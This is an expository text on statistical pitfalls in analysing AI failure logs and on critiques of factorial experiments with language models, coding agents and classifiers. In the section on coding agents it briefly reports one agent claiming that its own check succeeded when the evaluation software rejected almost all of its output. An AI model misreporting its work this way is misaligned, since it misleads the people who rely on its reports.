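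Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software for checking regressions, that standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size while the bias stays the same. A regression on a log of a million runs with the same mix would still estimate the effect of rain at 6.5 points, with a very narrow confidence interval.

### When the coefficient has a causal meaning

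A regression on a log estimates the effect of a condition if the analyst has measured all the confounders, the log contains both wet and dry runs at every level of those confounders (overlap), the equation has the right form, and the analyst has not adjusted for anything the condition caused.

No calculation on the log can verify the assumption that the list of confounders is complete. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption untestable from observational data alone, so only experiments or outside knowledge can support it. The paper discusses studies that compare published language models, where calendar time is a prominent confounder because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once.

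People who make decisions on the spot often use information they never write down. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of caseworkers who allocate housing partly on what they learn in conversation. A risk score fitted to the files will then give too low a rank to people whom the caseworkers helped because of unrecorded troubles. Safety drivers may create a similar problem if they take over whenever the rain looks dangerous. The log will then contain automated driving mainly in mild rain, labelled only as "rain".

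Recorded factors sometimes stand in for missing ones. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) cites a result that measured covariates can, under reasonable conditions, reduce the bias from unmeasured ones. If the log records the district but not the street lighting, adjusting for the district may remove some of the bias from the missing lighting data.

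#### Correlated conditions and empty cells

Rain and night coincide so often in the log that relatively few runs help to separate their effects. The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in rain that the other variables predict. Night predicts 54% of it, so the variance inflation factor is 2.2, and the standard error of the rain coefficient is about 1.5 times what it would be if rain and night were unrelated.

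Many researchers merge or drop variables when the inflation factor exceeds 4 or 10. Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, tested this practice on simulated data sets with 100 to 100,000 observations and inflation factors from 1 to 50. When the model was correct, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient about 95% of the time, even at the highest correlation. Collinearity did make the estimates less precise, by an amount that depended heavily on sample size. At an inflation factor of 50, the average error on a true coefficient of 2 was 0.99 with 100 observations and 0.03 with 100,000. They warn that dropping a variable only to lower the inflation factor can introduce omitted-variable bias. In the rain log, dropping night would lower the factor to 1 and change the estimate from 3.8 to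 6.5.

An empty cell is a more serious problem than a correlation. Without the 500 rainy-day runs, a regression with rain and night but no interaction fits the three remaining cells perfectly, with 7 points for rain and 1 point for night. It predicts a failure rate of 8% on a rainy day, but the true rate is 2%. The error arises because the regression estimates the effect of rain from night runs alone and applies it to the day. The missing cell aliases the interaction with the main effects, as in a fractional factorial, but in a fractional factorial the experimenter chooses which cells to leave out.

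A nearly empty cell is little better. With 20 rainy-day runs, there is a 67% chance of seeing no failure at all.

#### The form of the equation

The regression without an interaction is wrong even when all four cells contain data. It predicts failure rates of 0.8% on a dry day, 4.6% on a rainy day, 4.6% on a dry night and 8.4% on a rainy night. The predicted rate for a rainy day is more than twice the true rate. The fit is worst in the two small cells because they contribute little to the total squared error.

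Adding the rain × night term solves the problem here. With many factors, this is harder because a log will probably have no data for many of the combinations, so the analyst must assume that some interactions are zero. An experimenter who tests only a fraction of the combinations makes similar assumptions, but she can choose which interactions to keep distinct from other effects.

#### Adjusting for consequences

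Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Suppose that by day, rain causes failures only by wetting the camera lens. The system misses 1% of pedestrians when the lens is clean and 3% when it is wet. The lens is wet in half of the rainy runs and in none of the dry ones, which gives the 2% failure rate for rainy days. An analyst who adjusts for the lens will compare rainy and dry runs with clean lenses, find a 1% failure rate in both groups, and wrongly conclude that rain does not cause failures.

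Adjusting for the car's speed causes the same difficulty if the car slows down in rain, and adjusting for the number of retries causes it in a study of how a prompt format affects a language-model agent. It is safer to adjust for things settled before the condition arose, such as the route, the hour or the difficulty of the task.

### Which runs the log contains

A log can also be misleading if it omits some runs. Suppose engineers studying wet weather keep every rainy run, but keep all the failures and only a tenth of the successes in dry weather. For daytime driving, the log then contains 70 failures and 693 successes in dry weather, an apparent failure rate of 9.2%. The rate in rain is 2%, so rain seems to reduce failures.

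The error is smaller if the engineers keep all failures and a random tenth of successes throughout the log, whatever the weather. Both failure rates are then much too high, but the odds ratio for rain by day is (10/49) / (70/693) = 2.02, the same as in the complete log. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. Pearce (2026) explains in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that the way researchers choose the comparison group determines which ratio they estimate. If the engineers instead compare the failures with a random tenth of all runs, failed or not, they can calculate (10/50) / (70/700) = 2.0, which is the ratio of the failure rates. Either way, they need a sample of ordinary runs, which crash records often lack.

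A large log can still be unrepresentative. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) cites the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether a watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The study had more than 400,000 participants, but their average age was 41, and atrial fibrillation occurs almost exclusively in people over 65.

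The condition labels may also be wrong, since people or software often add them afterwards. Suppose the software that tags the driving log misses a random half of the rainy runs. By day this hardly matters, because only 250 mislabelled runs are added to 7,000 dry ones. At night, 1,000 mislabelled runs are added to 500 dry ones, which raises the "dry" failure rate from 2% to 6.7% and reduces the apparent effect of rain from 7 percentage points to 2.3.

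Labelling errors can do more harm when they are not random. Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, then estimated the pay gap between the two groups. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and it tended to miss the better-paid ones, whose longer advertisements mentioned remote work only once. The estimated gap was nearly 40% too low. A check of the advertisements labelled "remote" would have found very few errors, because the mistakes were mostly remote jobs labelled as not remote. Farahat therefore recommends that auditors read a sample from both groups without seeing the outcome. For a failure log, that means checking some runs labelled "dry" for rain without knowing which failed.

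### Interaction depends on the scale

If rain and darkness did not interact on the additive scale, the rainy-night failure rate would be 3%, as in the simulator example. A logistic regression multiplies the odds instead:

(1/99) × 2.02 × 2.02 = 0.0412, or a failure rate of about 4.0%

The true rate of 9% is well above both figures, but with a less extreme rate, the sign of the interaction could depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds. If the rainy-night rate were 3.5%, rain would add 1 point by day and 1.5 points at night, a positive interaction of half a point. But rain would double the odds of failure by day and multiply them by only 1.8 at night, so the product term in a logistic regression would be negative. From the same log, one analyst could correctly report that darkness increases the effect of rain, and another that darkness reduces it.

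The choice of scale also affects how badly a model without an interaction fits. On the full log, a logistic regression with only rain and night predicts 0.9% on a dry day, 2.9% on a rainy day, 2.9% on a dry night and 8.8% on a rainy night. These are closer to the true rates than the linear model's predictions, because the logistic model multiplies the odds, so rain and night together raise the predicted rate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

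Percentage points are usually the better scale for deciding where to drive or what to fix, because an extra point means ten more failures per thousand runs, whatever the starting rate. Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If rain raised the failure rate by day and lowered it at night, its effect would change direction on the new scale too.

### Odds ratios can change without confounding

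Analysts often check for confounding by adding a variable to the regression and seeing whether the condition's coefficient changes. Adding a variable that is unrelated to the condition leaves this coefficient unchanged in a linear regression, but can change it in a logistic regression even when there is no confounding.

For example, the document assistant's odds ratio for scans was 4.75 on both easy questions (5% failures with digital files, 20% with scans) and hard ones (40% and 76%). Suppose half the questions of each file type are easy and half are hard, as in a balanced experiment, so difficulty cannot be a confounder. The assistant then fails on 22.5% of all questions with digital files and 48% of those with scans. The odds are 0.29 and 0.92, so the overall odds ratio is 3.2.

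Both odds ratios are correct, but 4.75 applies to questions of equal difficulty and 3.2 to the whole collection. They differ because odds grow faster than failure rates, so the odds of an average rate are not the average of the odds. Differences in failure rates can be averaged directly. The increases of 15 and 36 points average to 25.5 points, which is the difference between 22.5% and 48%.

The odds ratio is noncollapsible, meaning that it can change when a variable is added to the regression. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that this change occurs even in an ideal randomised trial, however large. Pearce notes that the ratio of two failure rates does not have this problem. According to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, the change grows with the effects of the condition and of the added variable, and it is zero if either has no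 effect.

The shift is small when failures are rare in every group, because odds and rates are then nearly equal. It matters little for a vehicle that fails once in thousands of runs, but it is a real concern for a language-model benchmark with failure rates near 50%. An analyst can avoid it by using the fitted model to predict failure rates with and without the condition, then comparing those rates.

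### When a log is enough

An analyst can predict failures in an unchanged mix of conditions without knowing what causes them. If next year's runs are distributed like last year's and the system stays the same, the operator can expect 270 failures in 10,000 runs. Confounding does not affect this prediction, because rain and darkness will keep occurring together. Even the linear regression without an interaction gives exactly this total.

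The regression mispredicts the overall failure rate when the mix of runs across cells changes. With equal numbers of runs in each cell, the same regression predicts 4.6%, but the true rate is 3.5%. Reweighting the observed cell rates to the new mix gives the correct overall rate if the rate within each cell stays the same.

Failure rates estimated from logs may not hold in a new setting if unrecorded conditions also change. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study this problem for text in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Past results can be reweighted only on features that the analysis captures, which may leave out who wrote a text or details that its numerical summary loses. Performance estimates for the new setting can then be too optimistic. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate a worst case, which is more severe when the missing variables predict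 the model's errors better and when their distribution differs more between the old and new data. Neither quantity can be measured directly, so they use the strength of recorded variables as a guide to plausible values.

A log can also support a causal estimate if chance or an arbitrary rule decided which cases got the condition. This is called a natural experiment. König and colleagues describe one from research by Lesci and co-workers on tokenisation, which splits text into pieces for a language model. Developers give the most frequent pieces their own entries in the model's vocabulary, up to an arbitrary number. Pieces just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same frequency, so comparing them, a method called regression discontinuity, shows the effect of having an entry. The result applies to pieces near the cutoff and may not hold for very common or very rare ones.

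Operators may find natural experiments in their own records. If a service sends each request to whichever server is free, the requests on two types of server should be about equally hard, so a difference in failure rates suggests that the type of server affects failures. The operator can partly check whether the requests are equally hard by comparing their length and subject. A self-driving shuttle that follows a fixed timetable gives a fairer comparison of wet and dry weather than a test fleet whose drivers choose when to go out, provided the operator doesn't cancel trips in the worst storms.

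### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Where neither chance nor an experimenter assigned the conditions, an analyst can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain her result. The idea goes back to the debate about smoking. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues argued that confounding alone could not explain the link with lung cancer, since nobody had found a factor strong enough to do so. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes a modern version, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. For a ratio of failure rates RR above 1:

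E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

At night, the failure rate is 2% in dry runs and 9% in rainy ones, a ratio of 4.5. The E-value is 4.5 + √(4.5 × 3.5) = 8.5. Suppose the real cause is unlit streets, which the log does not record. To explain the whole ratio, unlit streets would have to be 8.5 times as common in the rainy runs as in the dry ones and also multiply the failure rate by 8.5. The first condition would hold if every rainy-night run took place on unlit streets and only 12% of dry-night runs did.

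A confounder with a weaker link on one side needs a stronger link on the other. If it is A times as common under the condition and multiplies the failure rate by B, the largest ratio that it can produce alone is:

A × B / (A + B − 1)

Setting A and B to 8.5 gives 4.5, and the E-value is simply the solution for which A and B are equal.

Whether 8.5 is large depends on the setting, and the recorded factors provide a comparison. Night is 12 times as common in the rainy runs as in the dry ones, and it multiplies the failure rate by at most 4.5. An unrecorded factor that strong could produce a ratio of up to 3.5. It could reduce the night-time ratio for rain from 4.5 to about 1.3, but it could not explain all of it.

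The daytime result is much weaker. The ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.4, so a hidden factor as strong as night could explain it completely. Chance could nearly explain it too, since the log has only ten failures on rainy days and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, about 1.04 to 3.9, barely excludes 1.

For linear regressions, Cinelli and colleagues offer a similar measure, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the condition and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to remove the estimated effect. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off as for the E-value, in which a confounder with a weaker link to the outcome must have a stronger link to the condition. In the regression with rain and night, the coefficient of 3.77 is about seven times its standard error,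 yet its robustness value is only 6.7%. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to how well a result would survive a missing variable. But night itself explains only about 0.5% of the remaining variation in failures, so a confounder that explained 6.7% would have to be unusually strong.

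## Factorial experiments on AI systems and what they found

### Three instructions in one prompt

Companies that use language models to write software often put several instructions into one prompt. They may ask for machine-readable output, tell the model to act as an experienced developer, and stress that the job is urgent. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial experiment on these three factors. The format was free text, JSON or XML (two common data formats). The persona was absent, a generic developer or a senior Python developer. The urgency was absent, moderate (a request to be thorough) or extreme (an emergency with a job at stake). For each of the 27 combinations, five OpenAI models wrote one program for each of 164 problems, for a total of 22,140 programs. Each program had to pass all of the several hundred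 tests for its problem.

Most main effects were small. GPT-4o-mini solved 78.1% of problems on average with free text, 75.4% with JSON and 82.0% with XML. Its average rose from 76.6% without urgency to 80.2% with extreme urgency. Changing the persona shifted the average by at most 1.7 points in any of the four standard models.

The headline result is an interaction. With all three instructions in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini fell short of what the separate effects predicted by 7.6 points on average and by 12.2 points in the worst combination. The average shortfall was 4.2 points for GPT-4o, while the two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted. For GPT-4o-mini's worst combination, the published percentages convert to these counts:

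| Instructions in the prompt | Problems solved (of 164) |
|---|---|
| None | 121 |
| JSON only | 130 |
| Senior developer only | 117 |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 |
| All three, if the effects added up | 140 |
| All three, observed | 120 |

The shortfall is 20 problems, or 12.2 points, but the model solved only one problem fewer than with the bare prompt. The instructions' effects were not additive, which does not mean that combining them made the model worse. Six of the eight triple combinations beat the bare prompt, and the lowest score in any cell, 115 problems, came from the generic persona alone.

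Jadhav and colleagues call the 7.6-point shortfall a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction is usually what remains after subtracting both the separate effects and the two-way interactions. Their measure subtracts only the separate effects, so it still contains all three two-way interactions, which can be calculated from the published averages. For example, the nine cells without a persona average 79.5%, and the scores of five of them follow from the other published figures. The remaining four cells, which combine a format with urgency, must therefore average 79.0%. The separate effects predict 89.0%, so the interaction of format and urgency is −10.0 points. The same calculation gives +1.3 points for format and persona, +1.0 for persona and urgency, and about +0.1 for the true three-way interaction. The four interactions add up to −7.6 points.

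A smaller experiment on format and urgency would therefore have found almost all of the effects. Format and urgency each helped on their own, but using both gave less than the sum of their separate gains, possibly because both fixed the same weakness in the replies to the bare prompt. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of problems with the bare prompt and averaged about 88% with either format. JSON seems unlikely to make a model so much better at programming. The researchers' software used a different routine to extract code from free text, and that routine may have missed correct programs. Jadhav and colleagues instead suggest that the model's hidden reasoning makes a fixed output template useful. They logged the extraction method for every reply, so they could check whether missed programs explain the difference.

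The study compared pairs of cells with McNemar's test, which counts the problems that the model solved in one cell but not the other. It did not test the interaction itself for significance. For GPT-4o-mini, it compared the best single instruction with the worst triple combination. The published odds ratio implies that the model solved 22 problems only with the single instruction and six only with the triple combination. Picking the best and worst cells after seeing the results exaggerates the significance of the difference between them.

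These counts imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for one combination's shortfall, so 12.2 points is only about two standard errors from zero, and it is the largest of eight values. The eight shortfalls are also not independent, because the bare prompt's score enters each calculation twice. If that score were 2 points too low, every shortfall would be 4 points too high. The averaged format-urgency interaction is better supported, at about three standard errors from zero.

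The evidence for some of the study's practical advice is weaker. Jadhav and colleagues recommend XML partly because JSON produced larger shortfalls than XML in GPT-4o-mini (10.7 points against 4.6), but in GPT-4o XML produced the larger ones (7.3 points against 1.1). XML is still the better choice for these two models, but only because its triple combinations solved more problems on average. The claim that the weakness depends on the model family is based on two models per family. The GPT-4.1 models also solved 87% to 90% of problems with the bare prompt, which left less room for any instruction to help.

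### How large an effect looks depends on the levels

An experimenter who wants to know which part of a system causes most failures can cross the parts. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, did this for a system that answers questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can find similar passages, searches 4,876 passages, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. They crossed three embedding models with two language models and put 100 questions to each of the six combinations. An answer was correct if it agreed with the reference answer, and grounded if the retrieved passages supported it. The results, in per cent, were:

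| Embedding model | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 95 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 77 | 76 | 96 | 87 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 75 | 73 | 92 | 82 |

The embedding model had a large main effect on correctness, and the language model had almost none. For groundedness, the two factors interacted. Changing from Gemini to GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 or 10 points with the weaker embedding models but raised it by 2 points with Kanon. Kanon retrieved the right passage for 86% of questions and the others for just over half, so Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 invents more when it receives irrelevant passages. A direct test would assign right and wrong passages to both language models.

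The evidence for this interaction is moderate. Its p-value is 0.017, but Butler and Butler tested three outcomes (correct, grounded, and both together). The result just misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167 for three tests, though that correction is somewhat strict here because the outcomes overlap.

They found no interaction for correctness and concluded that the gains from the two components are additive. There are too few data to establish that. The interaction estimates are only 1 point, but the published test result implies that their standard errors are at least 3.4 points, so an interaction of 7 points in either direction would be compatible with the results.

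Butler and Butler's conclusion that retrieval matters more than the language model depends on which products they compared. The three embedding models differed by up to 34 points in retrieval accuracy, while both language models were among the strongest available. Adding a much weaker language model might have changed the ranking of the two factors. The grader was GPT-5.2, one of the two language models under test, although an internal review put its grading accuracy at 99%. Butler and Butler also disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon, so an independent replication would be valuable.

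Settings that researchers regard as routine can have effects as large as a change of model. Digital scans of tissue samples are too large for a language model to read whole, so researchers usually give it small pieces called patches. In earlier studies, the model often assessed each patch separately, and researchers took its most frequent answer as the result. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with showing the model all patches together, using every combination of four patch sizes, three magnifications and three numbers of patches, for a total of 72 cells.

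The experiment ran in stages to save money. The first stage ran GPT-5 in all 72 cells, but on only 100 slides, 20 from each of five question sets. Its purpose was to choose factors, not to test significance, because the same slides recurred in every cell. Showing the patches together gave the most consistent benefit. The second stage checked this on all 934 questions, at the patch settings common in earlier work. Showing the patches together raised accuracy in all five sets, by 2.1 to 12.5 points.

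They then tested all 36 combinations of the other three factors on all 934 questions, always showing the patches together. Large patches at low magnification worked best for identifying organs and types of cancer. For grading prostate cancer, which depends on finer detail, GPT-5 did better with medium-sized patches at higher magnification. An average over the tasks would have hidden this difference. Using more than 20 patches helped little.

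The best cell raised accuracy on cancer types from 15.1% under the earlier procedure to 43.9%, and on organs from 38.1% to 71.6%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Weihrauch and colleagues chose the best of 36 cells using the same questions on which they report the score. A single compromise setting for all tasks reached 39.5% and 62.9%, still a large improvement. So when a specialised pathology model gets its proper input and a general model gets the old patches, part of the measured difference between them comes from the patches.

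The full-scale comparison of separate and joint judging used only one patch setting, so it cannot show whether the benefit depends on patch size. The first stage suggested that it does for prostate grading, where separate judging got worse with larger patches. Some cells also did not reach their nominal level, because the prostate samples are small and 34% of the combinations of slide and setting had fewer than 30 patches to show.

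The third stage compared the old patch settings with the compromise setting on two more models and on 185 slides from a collection that had not been used to choose it. On these slides, accuracy rose by 23.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 3.8 for GPT-5. Judging by the published standard errors, only the Gemini 3 Flash gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

In the table for this stage, two of GPT-5's scores at the old patch settings appear to come from separate judging, although the table describes joint judging. For example, the baseline on expert-written questions is 39.1%, which matches the earlier result for separate judging. Adding the 12.5-point benefit of joint judging raises it to 51.6%, so the gain from better patches would be about 9 points instead of the 21 that the table implies.

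### One run per cell

In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to build statistical models of a word game in which players on a network form words and share letters. An agent had to write a program that either predicted a player's next action or simulated a whole session.

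The design crossed six factors: the agent, the task, the metric the agent had to optimise (two per task), three levels of reasoning effort, three choices of held-out data, and full or halved training data. This gave 144 cells with one run in each. The researchers discarded four runs whose simulators broke the rules of the game too often, leaving 140.

Higher effort used more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Claude Code's median use rose from 29,400 tokens at the lowest effort to 91,600 at the highest, and Codex's rose from 69,600 to 170,500. The effect on quality was much less clear. None of the four tests, one for each combination of task and metric, was significant after correction for multiple testing. However, all four estimated trends were positive and two had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, so a modest benefit remains possible.

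He and colleagues report stronger results for a "utility" score, which fell as effort rose for both agents on every task and metric, significantly in seven of the eight cases. The score puts two performance measures, dollars spent and time taken on a common scale, then adds half of each performance measure and subtracts half of the dollars and half of the time. If more effort takes more money and time but leaves performance unchanged, the score must fall. The result therefore mostly reflects money and time, and a user who cares more about accuracy than money could reach the opposite conclusion from the same runs. He and colleagues leave other weightings to future work.

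The experiment has no replicates, so there is no way to estimate directly how much two runs of the same cell would differ. The main analysis has 18 runs for each agent on each task and metric (16 in two cases). It fits an average, two terms for effort and three for the data. Everything else goes into the error term, including any interaction between effort and the amount of training data. If effort helped only when the agent had all the data, the interaction would inflate the error term and make the average effect of effort harder to detect. An analyst could add that interaction to the model, but would have to assume that the remaining interactions are negligible.

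The missing replicates matter even more for failures, because one can learn almost nothing about a cell's failure rate from a single run. All four discarded runs were simulations that used the pattern of changes between consecutive words as the metric. Half of the 72 simulation runs used that metric, so if it had no effect on failures, all four would still fall in that half about 6% of the time. This suggests that the metric may matter, but it does not show which settings cause the failures.

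The discarded runs are also the most informative for studying failure rates. In the most extreme case, an agent at maximum effort reported that its own check had succeeded, but the evaluation software rejected almost all of its simulated sessions. He and colleagues examine the discarded runs separately, but their estimates of the effect of effort apply only to the runs they kept.

They attribute the lack of replicates to cost, since the most expensive run took more than 70 minutes and cost $33. Most runs were far cheaper, with medians of $0.60 for Codex and $4.19 for Claude Code. Repeating even a dozen cells would have given a direct, if rough, estimate of the variation between runs. The military advice to cover more conditions before replicating makes sense for systems that behave consistently, but it is riskier for agents, whose results can vary from run to run.

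One comparison is confounded despite the factorial design. For Codex on the prediction task, the prompt wording differed between the runs with full and halved data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of halving the data. He and colleagues treat it as descriptive only.

### Eight runs for five factors

Image generators make large experiments easy to run, because a program can change one feature of a scene and leave the rest alone. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, used this to look for flaws he had planted in a shape classifier. He trained the classifier on 30,000 images in which squares were always on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right. The images also covered only five of 40 orientations. The classifier was right on 49.9% of balanced test images.

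To find the cause, Sarkar ran the classifier on a balanced set of 5,000 images that varied in shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. For each factor he calculated an F statistic, which compares the variation in the classifier's error between levels with the variation within levels. A factor with no effect has an F of about 1. Orientation had an F of 45.9 and horizontal position 2.1, and both were significant. He concluded that the method identified both planted flaws.

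It flagged both flaws, but it also found significant effects for all the other factors, size and vertical position, where he had planted no flaw. His stated rule is that a significant effect from an irrelevant factor means either that the model has wrongly learned a shortcut or that the training data has a gap, but his table leaves those two factors unlabelled. With 5,000 images, even a weak dependence will be significant, so a useful diagnosis also needs a minimum effect size.

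Horizontal position scored low because the planted shortcut is an interaction between shape and position, and the analysis covered only main effects. The classifier had learned that objects on the left are squares, which makes it better at classifying squares and worse at classifying hearts, so position makes little difference when averaged over the shapes. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need a fuller analysis and a larger design, and his first example is such a case.

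For testers without a large balanced set of images, he proposes a fractional factorial design with eight runs for five two-level factors. His supplement constructs the design by setting D = AB and E = AC, which makes it resolution III. He mislabels it as resolution IV, which would mean that main effects are not confounded with two-factor interactions.

A regular eight-run design can have at most four factors at resolution IV. Three factors in eight runs produce seven columns: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. A fourth factor can use the ABC column, which keeps it separate from the two-factor interactions, but a fifth has to share a column with AB, AC or BC. Five factors therefore need 16 runs to reach resolution IV, and setting E = ABCD in those runs gives resolution V.

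The mistake could have misled someone looking for the flaw that Sarkar planted. If the letters A to E stand for shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, in the order he lists them, then D = AB implies AD = B. The interaction of shape and horizontal position would appear as a main effect of size, and the tester would try to fix the wrong thing. The mistake does not affect his published results, because he used the 5,000 images instead of the eight-run design.

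Further training on images aimed at the two diagnosed flaws raised accuracy to 79.0%, but training on images drawn at random from the balanced set raised it to at least 82.4%. Sarkar treats the random images as an ideal reference because developers rarely have a perfectly balanced set. His method might be more useful when each new image is expensive.

In a second experiment, a model had to outline objects in artificial scenes. After retraining, its score rose from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1, but the F statistic for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar interprets this as sensitivity moving from one factor to another. That may be so, but F is the variation between levels divided by the variation within them. When a model makes almost no errors, the variation within levels can become tiny, so even a trivial effect can have a very large F. Reporting the error at each camera angle would show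 whether the effect matters.

### Error bars that are too short

A large number of outputs can give a false impression of precision. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a psychological survey of how strongly people express emotions such as guilt, pride and friendliness. Each model answered under three personas, one each from the United States, Mexico and Chile. The survey combined 12 emotions with four everyday situations, which made 48 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt 190 times per model and persona, collecting 164,160 answers, to get distributions comparable to those from a study of 598 people.

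The answers to a given prompt were so nearly identical that analysis of variance, which the human study had used, failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues switched to the Mann-Whitney test, which avoids this problem by comparing ranks. But that test still assumes independent observations, and 190 answers to one prompt are repeats of one item rather than answers from 190 participants.

The design effect described earlier shows how much this can matter. The 190 personas each answered 16 prompts about emotions that bring people together, such as guilt and friendliness, for a total of 3,040 ratings. If ratings of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.9, the design effect would be 1 + 0.9 × 189, or about 171. The 3,040 ratings would then carry about as much information on emotions and situations in general as 18 independent ones. If a test treats all 3,040 as independent, very small differences will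 be statistically significant.

The repeats do show how consistently a model answers a particular prompt, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues report the lack of variety as a finding. Agreement between the six models supports their main result better than the p-values do, and better than any number of repeats from one model could. All six made the American persona express sociable emotions more strongly than self-assertive ones, whereas the European Americans in the human study did the reverse.

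Their comparison of cultures confounded persona with language because, following the human study, they prompted the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish and the American persona in English. They then ran the Latin American personas in English as well, which supplied the missing cells. Gemini and DeepSeek had originally made the American persona more expressive, contrary to the human results, but with English prompts both models reversed and matched those results. The original result for these two models therefore depended on the prompt language, though a reader of the main comparison alone would have attributed it to culture.

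Error bars can also leave out variation that comes from the evaluation itself. A language model that grades answers may be strict or lenient, and different wordings of its instructions may change its verdicts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates these sources of variation by crossing them in a factorial experiment. Leaving out the interactions, the idea is:

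variance of the average score = item variance / items + judge variance / judges + wording variance / wordings

The usual standard error includes variation between items but not between judges. Suppose that pass-or-fail results vary between items with a standard deviation of 45 points, and that judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one judge and 100 items, the usual standard error is 4.5 points, and the standard error that includes both sources is 6.0. With 10,000 items, the first falls to 0.45 points, but the second is still 4.0. Adding items narrows the published interval but does not reduce the error from relying on one judge.

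In a simulation based on human votes between pairs of chatbots, Messing found that nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. In his applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

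The safety application used 141 responses from four chatbots to potentially harmful prompts, scored by three judges under five wordings of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings with eight repeats each would cost 120 times as much as one judge and one wording, and would reduce the standard error by only about another 5%. In this application, adding a second judge would reduce the error far more than adding a second run.

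These shares depend on the levels included in the experiment, as the ranking of components did in the legal study. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because the software cut off many of the resulting answers. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. He also estimated the differences between judges from only three judges, so another panel could give a noticeably different figure.

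Comparing operating conditions removes part of the problem. If one strict judge grades both the clean documents and the scans, its strictness lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. It does not cancel if the judge grades the conditions differently, for example by penalising answers that repeat a scanning error. In the legal study, GPT-5.2 graded its own answers and Gemini's, so any bias towards its own style would have skewed the comparison between the two. A tester can check for this by having a second judge grade a sample from every cell.

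### Do designed tests miss what breaks systems in use?

Critics of designed tests object that experimenters vary the factors they can think of and control, on test cases simpler than real work, while the failures that matter may come from something else. The experiments in this section are open to this objection, and several of the researchers concede parts of it in their limitations sections. Sarkar can examine only the factors his image generator lets him set. Jadhav and colleagues used short, self-contained programming problems, although their examples of practical use include software for unmanned aircraft. Messing points out that a test of toxic language without any coded hate speech would give a precise but incomplete result.

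Artificial cases can also differ from real ones in ways the experimenter does not notice. Sarkar showed this with a generator in which changing the drawing style also changed the size of the object by up to 30%. The F statistic for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while that for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who trusted the labels would have blamed style for failures caused partly by size. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because the experiment measures the effect of everything the generator changes along with the style.

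Some experimenters reply that choosing better factors and cases makes tests more realistic. Messing recommends running a small pilot on the factors that vary in deployment before the main test. Jadhav and colleagues argue that single-factor tests are unrealistic because real prompts combine several instructions, and they advise companies to test the complete prompt they use. Butler and Butler wrote open-ended legal questions because multiple-choice tests cannot reveal when a correct answer has no support in the sources. However, they wrote each question from a randomly chosen handbook passage, so the mix of topics reflects the handbook rather than what lawyers ask.

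Random assignment keeps overlooked factors from biasing the comparison. But if the experimenter unknowingly holds such a factor constant, the experiment measures the effect only at that level and cannot show whether it differs at others.

The best way to check whether an effect generalises is to repeat the comparison on new cases, as the pathology study did. Its compromise setting improved accuracy on the new slides for all three models, but the gain ranged from 3.8 to 23.4 points. This supports using the direction of an effect as a guide for similar systems, with much less confidence in its size. Even the direction may not carry over, since combining instructions produced a shortfall in both GPT-4o models but not in their successors.

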